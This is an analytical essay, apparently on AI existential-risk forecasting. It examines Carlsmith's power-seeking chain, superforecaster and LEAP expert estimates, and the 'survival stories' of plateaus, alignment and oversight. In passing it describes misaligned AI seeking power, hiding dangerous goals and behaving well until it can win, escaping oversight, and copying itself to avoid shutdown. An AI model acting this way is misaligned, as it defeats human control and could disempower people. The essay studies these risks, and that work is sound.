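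The experts' answers about AGI are hard to reconcile with the probabilities they gave the scenarios. The rapid scenario seems harder to reach than AGI, since it adds robots that can work in any home. But the experts' median probability for the rapid scenario by 2030 was 20%, while their answers about AGI imply a 20% chance only by 2039. If the rapid scenario required AGI, it could not be more likely than AGI by the same date. Perhaps panellists expect "rapid" to be voted the closest of the three descriptions even if AI falls well short of it. In that case, the chance they give to AI matching the best humans by 2030 is well below 20%.

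The experts also think AI could change society before it becomes AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that its impact by 2040 will be at least as large as agriculture's, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by then that their other answers imply.

Grace and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks was 2047, but the median date for the automation of all occupations was more than sixty years later, even though one could argue that an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. A direct forecast of when the rapid scenario will arrive would help show what LEAP's panellists mean. The institute asked for one in the eighth round, but its published highlights don't include the answers.

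### The case for a low weight

The best-known argument for expecting slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who is also one of LEAP's authors. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Somebody has to turn a new method into a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes can cost lives. They also doubt that good benchmark results carry over to messy real work.

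Many economists reason in a similar way about growth. Participants in the survey by Karger and colleagues cited slow adoption, possible infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies as reasons to expect growth close to recent trends. The economist Daron Acemoglu goes further and estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He thinks most of the tasks that AI could now take over are either of little value or ones it cannot yet do reliably.

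These are strong reasons to assign a low probability to society being transformed by 2030 or 2040. They are much weaker evidence about how capable AI will be, and the scenario questions explicitly exclude adoption. Slow adoption could still hold capabilities back indirectly, for example if disappointing sales led investors to cut spending, or if AI could learn some skills only through practice in real workplaces.

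People usually reply that AI may remove the bottlenecks itself. If AI systems can do AI research, developers might fit years of progress into months. According to METR (2025), which tests the abilities of AI systems, some people expect such an acceleration to transform the economy and others are sceptical. In some economic models that Trammell and Korinek (2023) review, automating both production and research makes growth accelerate without a fixed limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace human labour broadly, though they list regulation and physical limits among the obstacles that could prevent it. Defenders of the normal-technology view would say that those limits support their view, since laboratory experiments take time and power stations take years to build.

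The survey data suggest that economists disagree more about what very capable AI would do than about whether it will arrive. Karger and colleagues found that views about such AI's economic effects explain most of the disagreement over long-run forecasts, while views about the pace of AI progress explain much less. Disagreement about catastrophe could have a different source, because expecting little extra growth from AI doesn't commit an economist to any view about whether people could control it.

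Slow adoption supports a low catastrophe estimate only to the extent that AI must be widely adopted before it can cause a catastrophe. A forecaster might see a 5% chance that AI transforms society by 2050, because organisations change slowly, but a 40% chance of AGI by then. If AI could cause a catastrophe only after society had come to depend on it, an overall estimate of 1% would allow a risk of up to 20% given that transformation. If a sufficiently capable system could cause one from inside a single laboratory, the same estimate would allow a risk of at most 2.5% given AGI.

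## How a low risk within the fast world is argued for

Anyone who expects fast AI progress and still puts the overall risk near 1%, as the truster does, needs reasons to think the fast world is nearly safe. They usually defend this view with a chain of steps like Growiec and Prettner's, where the probability of each step is estimated given that the earlier ones have happened.

### Carlsmith's six steps

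The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, in roughly Ord's broad sense, by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

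| Step, by 2070 | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failure: some systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
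| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total risk is about 5%. If the fast world is one where such systems become feasible by 2070, it has a 65% probability, and the risk within it is about 8% (5% divided by 65%). As with AGI by 2050, the chance that the systems arrive late lowers this figure.

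Someone who accepts the 65% but wants an overall estimate of 1% must put the conditional risk at no more than about 1.5%, a fifth of Carlsmith's figure. They can do this without rejecting any step outright, by lowering each of the other five probabilities by a little over a quarter. Alignment difficulty, for example, would fall from 40% to 29%, and high-impact failure from 65% to 47%.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps in his argument, his total estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. A 1% estimate is therefore at the low end of what he found believable in 2021.

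By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. If he still gave feasibility 65%, his conditional risk must have risen above 15%. Even if he had become certain of feasibility, his conditional risk would have to be above 10%. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. He gave no date this time and no new numbers for the steps, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from faster expected progress and how much from greater worry about where it leads.

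### Where superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith

In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the same six steps. They worked alone at first and later challenged each other's views on a shared platform. These were their median answers in May 2023:

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product of the superforecasters' medians so far |
|---|---|---|---|
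| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the early steps. Their medians imply a 42% chance that people can build powerful AI, have strong reasons to, and find it hard to align, which is twice Carlsmith's 21%. After the step about high-impact failure, the two estimates are close, and both imply at least a one in ten chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070.

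Most of the difference comes from disempowerment, where Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the superforecasters' 5%. Substituting his figure alone would raise their product from 0.2% to 1.7%. His probabilities for high-impact failure and catastrophe are each about two and a half times theirs.

The last step is partly a question about values. If AI systems took all power from humans and then ran the world well, some people would call it a catastrophe and others would not. Two forecasters could expect the same events and still answer 40% and 95%. Leaving this step out gives the estimates for permanent loss of control, which are 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

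When Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters' median was 1%, five times the product in the table. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster was consistent, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose Anna gives two steps 50% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 50%, and Carla gives both 10%. Their totals are 5%, 5% and 1%, so the median total is 5%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives only 1%. Some superforecasters may also have given a total that didn't match their own steps. Either way, the 1% summarizes what they believed better than the 0.2% does. With a weight of 80%, it implies a conditional risk of about 1.25%.

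Carlsmith did not shift his view much towards the superforecasters'. He found little in their written arguments to change his mind, and doubted that their record on short-range questions is good evidence of how well they can forecast 2070. But he counted the result as some evidence against his own view.

### Whether AI would seek that much power

Some philosophers dispute the alignment step in the chain, though optimism about alignment plays no part in the superforecasters' low total. A common reason to expect trouble is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all try to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting trouble needs a much stronger version of this idea than its defenders have established.

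Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, even if power would be useful to an AI system, the system would have to want it so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it. Ordinary misalignment doesn't imply such extreme motives. For example, an AI that slightly overrates the value of people drinking green tea is misaligned but poses little danger.

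Thorstad accepts that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. In one experiment, a system that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he argues that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand far more about what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

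That conversation is good evidence that the model can identify what people consider wrong, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do when acting on its own with a great deal to gain. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with dangerous goals would have reasons to hide them, and such a system could give the same reassuring answer.

Thorstad's conclusion also doesn't imply a low number. He argues that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, which could be true even if its probability were 10% or 30%. To lower Carlsmith's total to 1.3% through alignment difficulty alone, a reader would have to cut that step from 40% to 10%, which would make the conditional risk 2%. Thorstad's argument might well persuade someone to do this, but they would have to choose the 10% figure themselves.

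### What might stop a failure from growing

The largest disagreement is about disempowerment, so the case for a low risk depends heavily on what would happen after powerful AI systems started to misbehave. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave several reasons for optimism, which Hadshar collected from their teams' written summaries.

One argument was that people in remote places would be hard to kill. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team thought an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

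More worried forecasters replied that an AI might kill these people without hunting them. For example, it could reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers. These scenarios require enormous power over nature, so the argument from remoteness still seems a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than other AI disasters. It does much less to rule out those other disasters, because villagers in Papua New Guinea could survive even if a tenth of humanity died or humans permanently lost control. Carlsmith points out that an AI system might gain most of its power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services.

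People would also fight back. One team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, any of which might attack an AI system while it was trying to secure mines, chip supplies and robot factories. Defenders could use AI too, for instance to develop vaccines against engineered diseases.

The argument that people would defend themselves against a hostile AI assumes they would know they were under attack. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system could have good reason to behave well long after people started using it, because open resistance would be too risky until it was likely to win. In the meantime, people might give it control of important services because it ran them more efficiently. The self-defence argument is persuasive for AI that is roughly as capable as its opponents, but it weakens the further AI pulls ahead. A forecaster who relies on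 it should therefore say how far ahead AI gets in the fast world.

Others expect early accidents to lead to better rules. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may steal money or seize control of infrastructure before anything worse happens, and that people could contain these failures. Governments might then pass laws or sign treaties, and companies might recall products. One precedent is the decline of nuclear power in the United States after several well-known accidents.

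Rapid progress weakens the argument that learning from accidents will keep the risk low, because it leaves less time between a warning and a disaster. Competition weakens it too, if companies that pay for safety fall behind those that don't. Learning from accidents is therefore a better reason for a low residual risk than for a low conditional risk. People may have decades to learn in the benign world but only a few years in the fast one.

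The accidents would also have to be the kind that could lead to a ban on more powerful AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that an accident could do this if it was large, if AI had clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't easily fix the problem. Small accidents are likely but wouldn't convince people that a ban is needed, while an accident that killed half of humanity would convince the survivors but is much less likely. Even very large numbers of deaths don't always lead to bans. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and cars kill more than a million.

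A forecaster can easily count this argument twice. Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failure already accounts for the possibility that people learn from earlier warnings. The next estimate, for disempowerment, is conditional on a trillion dollars of damage, which means those warnings weren't enough. The damage could still serve as a much stronger warning, but the estimate should also reflect the failure to act on the earlier ones.

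### A longer horizon and a broader event

A low conditional risk can also come from the wording of the question. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

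Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't credit the debate.

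Almost all of the disagreement between the two groups is about what happens after highly capable AI arrives. They nearly agreed on how likely it is that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. If there is no risk without such AI, dividing each group's overall risk estimate by its probability of such AI gives a conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

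The argument for low risk is partly about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics apparently expected very capable AI this century but thought humans would stay in charge for centuries more. Some argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that some tasks would still require humans for a long time.

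The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40% when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including extinction, a halving of the human population and a severe decline in well-being. The concerned group's estimate was a third higher than the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times as high on the narrower question.

The horizon and the definition changed together, so we can't measure their separate effects. But the longer horizon alone can't explain the rise from 0.12% to 30% if the yearly risk is constant. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, implies only about 1.5% over a thousand years. To reach 30%, they must have expected the danger to rise after 2100, or thought the broader harms much more likely than extinction or collapse, or both. Their low estimate for this century was not a general claim that advanced AI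 is safe, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The sceptics also tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities could change their minds. One of the most useful questions was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, on average.

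The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and found the concerned ones through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, so the size of the disagreement isn't representative of forecasters in general. The participants' near-agreement about the technology is more informative, since the organisers didn't select for it.

### Four safeguards in sequence

Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity could be saved from AI. In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the necessary research. In *alignment*, powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. In *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals do. AI destroys humanity only if none of the four stories comes true.

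If each of the four fails half of the time, given that the earlier ones have failed, the total risk is 6.25%. For a total of 1%, each has to fail only about 32% of the time, since 0.32 to the fourth power is about 0.01. A 68% success rate may not sound especially optimistic, which helps to explain why 1% can seem like a moderate estimate.

Much of the safety in that calculation comes from never reaching the fast world. The chance that both plateaus fail is about 10%, and this is the weight on extremely powerful AI. The conditional risk is also 10%, the chance that alignment and oversight then fail as well. Someone who thinks extremely powerful AI is more likely than that must expect more from the last two safeguards to keep the total at 1%:

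| Chance that neither plateau happens | Conditional risk for a 1% total | How often alignment and oversight can each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 5% | 22% |
| 50% | 2% | 14% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 11% |

A ban that stops powerful AI from appearing would prevent the fast world, so the possibility of a ban lowers the weight on that world. A forecaster who has already lowered the weight for this reason can't use the same ban to lower the risk within the fast world.

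Cappelen and colleagues doubt that alignment and oversight are reliable enough for such a low total. Companies will want AI workers that help them beat their rivals, so developers will build systems whose goals conflict with those of many humans. AI systems and people may also compete for resources and for control of each other. Oversight depends on things that can fail, such as human monitors and shutdown switches, and new abilities will sometimes outpace the methods for controlling them. Developers who did achieve safe AI would be tempted to make it more powerful, which could make it unsafe again.

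The last two safeguards could also fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extremely powerful AI, and alignment fails 14% of the time. If oversight also fails 14% of the time, the total risk of catastrophe is about 1%. But an AI system in conflict with humanity would try to escape oversight. If that raises the failure rate of oversight to 50%, the total risk rises to 3.5%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, but over a few thousand years. Part of their case against oversight is that small risks accumulate over such a long time, and that argument is much weaker for the years to 2100. They also count a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction, even if nobody dies. A reader could therefore accept their reasoning and still defend a 1% estimate of extinction this century.

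### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of several steps leads to estimates that are low because of the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give a step a probability close to 100%, so every additional step lowers the total, whether or not it adds real doubt. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, the total is about 60%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% gets about 20%.

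People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Two failures each have an 80% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, so each has a 45% chance overall. Multiplying 45% by 45% gives about a 20% chance of both. But the first failure would be strong evidence that AI is hard to control and should raise the chance of the second to 72%, which makes the correct chance of both 32.5%.

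This could matter a lot for the superforecasters' 5% estimate for disempowerment. It applies to a world where alignment has proved difficult, people have used dangerous systems anyway, and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictured that world vividly might give a higher number. But a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and losing all power over the future is a very different kind of event.

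A chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. For example, people might build power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity, without strong economic incentives. Carlsmith accepted this point and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to his 5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

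Carlsmith replies that short arguments can also mislead, because some events need many things to happen first, and a forecaster who estimates the total directly may forget some of them. As a check, he reduced his chain to three steps. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty, and 20% to a catastrophe if both happen, which again multiply to about 5%. The match is reassuring but isn't independent evidence, since he already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

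A participant in the 2022 tournament raised a related suspicion in a comment on Hadshar's post. The commenter recalled that about an eighth of one group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's chain, and thought that people who can't imagine a step clearly drift towards even odds, which would push the total towards 5% regardless of the facts. This is plausible because six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. For someone whose considered view is 1%, such a bias would make the chain's estimate too high.

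The direction of the bias also depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires the long chain of events. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that safeguards fail, so adding a fifth safeguard that works half the time would cut their 6.25% risk of catastrophe to about 3%. Someone could instead list ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If each had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of survival would be about 35%, and the same habit of avoiding probabilities near 100% would make the danger look too large.

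## Whether the published estimates add up

Several surveys have asked the same group for an overall estimate of AI risk and for an estimate that assumes fast progress. From those two answers, we can calculate how likely fast progress would have to be for them to be consistent, and compare that with the probability the group gave elsewhere. Most groups' estimates are consistent by this test, although some appear inconsistent until we account for differences in the dates or events the questions covered.

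### The 2026 expert panel

The most recent figures come from LEAP's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe directly, both overall and under LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios for 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' overall medians.

| Catastrophe by | Overall | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid | Implied weight on rapid progress |
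|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 24% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 37.5% |

The last column treats slow progress as the only alternative to rapid progress. For example, the implied weight for 2050 is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25%.

All three rows are about rapid progress by 2030, so a forecaster can give it only one weight. The rows give different answers because the calculation leaves out moderate progress, which the panel thinks is the most likely of the three scenarios. If moderate progress is more dangerous than slow progress, it accounts for some of the difference between the overall risk and the slow-world risk, and rapid progress accounts for less of it. Each implied weight is therefore a maximum, and the strictest is the 24% for 2030. LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario an average of 23% in 2025, which is just under that limit, and a median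 of 20% in February 2026, which also fits.

With the 2025 averages of 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid progress, we can solve for the risk the panel never stated:

r(moderate) = (p − 0.28 × r(slow) − 0.23 × r(rapid)) / 0.49

This gives about 0.10% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Each figure lies between the slow and rapid ones, as it should if danger rises with speed. The February 2026 medians, scaled up to total 100%, give 0.12%, 1.3% and 4.4%, which are nearly the same.

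On these numbers, moderate progress is hardly more dangerous than slow progress until 2050, but more than twice as dangerous by 2100. One possible reason is that AI in the moderate world falls short of the best humans in 2030 and overtakes them later, which would leave decades before 2100 in which something could go wrong.

The result for 2030 is sensitive to small changes. If the weight on rapid progress were 25%, with the extra two points coming from moderate progress, the moderate risk would be 0.06%, which is lower than the slow-world risk. Rounding could matter even more, because a published median of 0.3% could stand for anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, which would put the implied weight for 2030 between 18% and 29%. People also tend to choose round numbers, and five of the six conditional medians in the table are 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. If the experts' real estimate for the rapid world by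 2050 were 4% instead of 5%, the implied weight would rise from 25% to 33%.

The panel's forecasts for catastrophe from any cause provide another check. The median expert put that risk by 2100 at 10% overall and 15% if progress is rapid, and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. Since the AI risk in the slow world is 2%, the total risk there should be nearly 7%. An overall risk of 10% then implies a weight of about 40% on rapid progress, close to the 37.5% from the AI figures alone. Subtracting the AI risk leaves about 5% for everything else in both worlds, so the experts apparently think the speed of AI progress hardly affects other dangers, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. These are rough calculations using medians from the same people, so the agreement is reassuring but not independent evidence.

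Anyone who accepts the experts' conditional figures would find it hard to defend an overall estimate of 1% for 2030 or 2050, though 1% fits comfortably for dates in between. For 2030, the experts put the risk at 1% if progress is rapid, so an overall estimate of 1% would require rapid progress to be certain. For 2050, they put the risk at 1% even if progress is slow, so an overall estimate of 1% would leave no room for faster progress to add risk.

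The institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high. More ordinary harm depends much less on the speed of progress. The median expert expects the FBI to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses for 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid.

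Speed itself may not cause all of the increase in catastrophic risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an election. Someone might expect a weak economy after the Democrats win because a weak economy helps them win, without thinking that their victory would do any harm. Similarly, governments that leave AI developers alone might make both rapid progress and catastrophe more likely. This doesn't affect the implied weights, because the rule of total probability uses only the risk in each world, whatever its cause. But it does matter for estimating how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk.

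The text of the institute's summary gives catastrophe medians only for experts. To test superforecasters' estimates the same way, we have to use surveys from 2022 and 2023.

### The tournament's follow-up survey

In a survey after the 2022 tournament, participants estimated how likely extinction would be if advanced AI arrived, a question the tournament hadn't included. Hadshar compares the respondents' answers with their own tournament forecasts. The medians are based on answers from 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts.

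| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, overall | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if growth explodes by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if growth explodes by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

AGI here means AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, and explosive growth means growth of more than 15% in a year.

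If there is no risk without AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' numbers imply a 22.5% probability of AGI by then (0.225/1). Any residual risk would lower that figure, so 22.5% is the maximum. Their median probability was about 13%, well below it. At 13%, AGI by 2070 adds 0.13 percentage points to the overall risk of 0.225%. The other 0.095 points must come from the 87% of futures without AGI by 2070, so the risk in those futures is about 0.11%. This is not surprising, because they include futures where AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100.

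Explosive growth accounts for much less of the total. The superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance, so it adds only about 0.04 percentage points, or a sixth of their overall extinction risk. Their estimates are coherent for this condition too, but they imply that most of the risk came from futures in which the economy never grows that fast.

The estimates would not agree under a looser definition of AGI. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2060 that AGI exists. If AGI in that sense carried a 1% risk of extinction by 2100, it would contribute half a percentage point of extinction risk, more than twice their overall estimate. So they can't have meant their 1% to apply to AGI defined this loosely.

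The event being estimated is less clear than the dates. The tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI, but the survey's was about human extinction, assuming AGI by 2070. Read literally, the survey question includes extinction from asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war. The tournament superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%, so on that reading, AGI might not change the total risk.

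Most respondents probably understood that the survey was about AI. But if half of their 1% came from other causes, the risk from AI given AGI would be only 0.5%, and the maximum weight would double to 45%. Hadshar's observation that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates when they assumed AGI also depends on respondents having counted only risk from AI.

In the survey, the experts' extinction estimate is about nine times the superforecasters'. It is still six times as high when both groups assume AGI by 2070, so most of the disagreement is not about whether AGI will arrive by then. This supports the organisers' view that the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting a slowdown.

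Extending the horizon to 2200 narrows the gap more, to a little over twofold. The superforecasters' conditional estimate triples between 2100 and 2200, while the experts' rises by only a sixth. Like the sceptics in the 2023 debate, the superforecasters seem to have expected a long delay between very capable AI and the worst outcomes. But there were so few experts that a handful of different answers could have changed their medians, and slightly different numbers of experts answered the overall and conditional questions.

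Superforecasters have since become more confident that AGI will arrive. Answers from LEAP's superforecasters to the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 imply about a 40% chance by 2047, and more by 2070. If the 2022 group raised its probability of AGI to 40% and kept its conditional risk at 1%, its overall estimate would have to be at least 0.4%. To keep the overall estimate at 0.225%, the group would have to lower the conditional risk to 0.56% or less. However, the 2026 definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to satisfy, and a lower conditional risk may be appropriate.

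### Good Judgment's separate questions about AGI

In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the steps in Carlsmith's argument and also answered some simpler questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that it escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. Their overall estimate for 2200 must be at least that high, since AGI could also arrive after 2070 and cause a catastrophe.

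The same project estimated only a 1% chance of Carlsmith's six-step scenario, but that scenario has to be complete by 2070, 47 years after the forecast, while the simpler question allows 177 years. At a constant yearly rate, a 1% risk over 47 years would grow to about 3.7% over 177 years. A constant rate isn't realistic for a technology that may not exist yet, but the example shows that the longer horizon is more than enough to explain the difference between the two estimates.

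Carlsmith's scenario is also narrower, because a catastrophe could count under the simpler question without following his steps. This is another reason to expect the 2.4% estimate to be higher than the 1% estimate, although we can't separate its effect from that of the horizon.

The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% that these superforecasters gave to Carlsmith's first step. The systems in that step must excel at tasks that bring power but needn't do everything a human can, so they could arrive before AGI. Carlsmith accepts that the numbers are compatible but leaves open whether the definitions differ enough to justify a twofold gap.

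The choice of weight matters when we work backwards from the overall 1%, because a weight of 40% doubles the conditional risk by 2070 from 1.25% to 2.5%. We can't use the 6% estimate to choose between the weights, because it covers another 130 years.

Both groups of superforecasters answered a question about AGI by 2070 and its consequences by 2200, so we can compare their estimates. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the medians were 13% for AGI and 3% for extinction if it arrives, which multiply to 0.39%. Good Judgment's 2.4% is about six times as high, because its forecasters put the chance of AGI about three times higher and the risk after it arrives about twice as high. The difference in risk may be mostly a matter of definition, since an existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone. So the groups may have agreed fairly closely about how dangerous AGI would be, while disagreeing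 a great deal about whether to expect it by 2070.

### How medians can mislead

All of these calculations combine the medians of a group, so they can go wrong in the same way as the product of Good Judgment's medians for Carlsmith's steps. Give Anna, Ben and Carla new numbers, with no risk outside the fast world:

| Forecaster | Weight | Conditional risk | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
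| Ben | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Carla | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |

Each forecaster's estimates are consistent, but multiplying the median weight by the median conditional risk gives 1%, five times the median overall estimate. The median weight is Ben's and the median conditional risk is Carla's, and no forecaster holds both views. If a survey had published only the medians for the conditional risk and the overall estimate, we would calculate an implied weight of 10%, although the median weight is 50%.

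Medians can also fit together when individual answers don't. Suppose three people all give the fast world a weight of 50% and a risk of 2%, with no residual risk, which implies an overall risk of 1%. If their stated overall estimates are 0.1%, 1% and 10%, two of them have contradicted themselves. The median is still 1%, but only because one of the inconsistent estimates is too low and the other is too high.

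Murphy and colleagues used averages for the scenarios in 2025 because averages add up to 100% if each person's probabilities do. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, while the median was 20% and the middle half of answers ranged from 10% to 30%. But the calculation for the moderate world combines scenario averages with median catastrophe risks. It would be better to have averages for both, or each person's answers.

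Even with averages, multiplying the weight by the conditional risk doesn't generally give the overall estimate. Anna, Ben and Carla have an average weight of 50% and an average conditional risk of 10.7%, which multiply to 5.35%, but their average overall estimate is 5.1%. The two figures would be equal only if people's weights were uncorrelated with their conditional risks. Ben's estimate accounts for nearly all of the 5.1%, and Anna and Carla both think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

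One of the tests still works with medians. If every panellist's risk estimate for rapid progress is at least as high as their own overall estimate, the median for rapid progress can't be lower than the overall median, because raising some numbers in a list and lowering none can't lower the median. For the same reason, if every panellist considers slow progress the safest case, the overall median can't be lower than the median for slow progress. The panellists' written reasons suggest that most of them meet these conditions, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt.

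LEAP's experts pass this test at all three dates. A failure would have meant that at least one panellist gave incoherent estimates or believed that faster progress is safer. The exact implied weights are less reliable, so little can be concluded from the difference between 24% and 37.5%.

A survey can avoid the problem by doing the calculation for each respondent and then taking the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the share of catastrophic risk that comes from AI. The median expert's share in the rapid world was 67%, which happens to match the ratio of the two medians, 10% and 15%. Calculating each expert's implied weight on rapid progress would similarly show how many of them have consistent views.

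### Very small probabilities

The way a survey asks for a small probability can affect the answer more than any disagreement about AI. In research published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, one group of respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median was 5%. Another group gave it as one chance in some number, after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, and their median was one in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

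The format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell how much of the difference each one caused. The format might matter because 1% looks like almost nothing on a percentage scale, and one in a million takes several zeros to type. Examples of rare events encourage people to think about much smaller numbers, but they may also pull answers too low. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so we can't say which group came closer.

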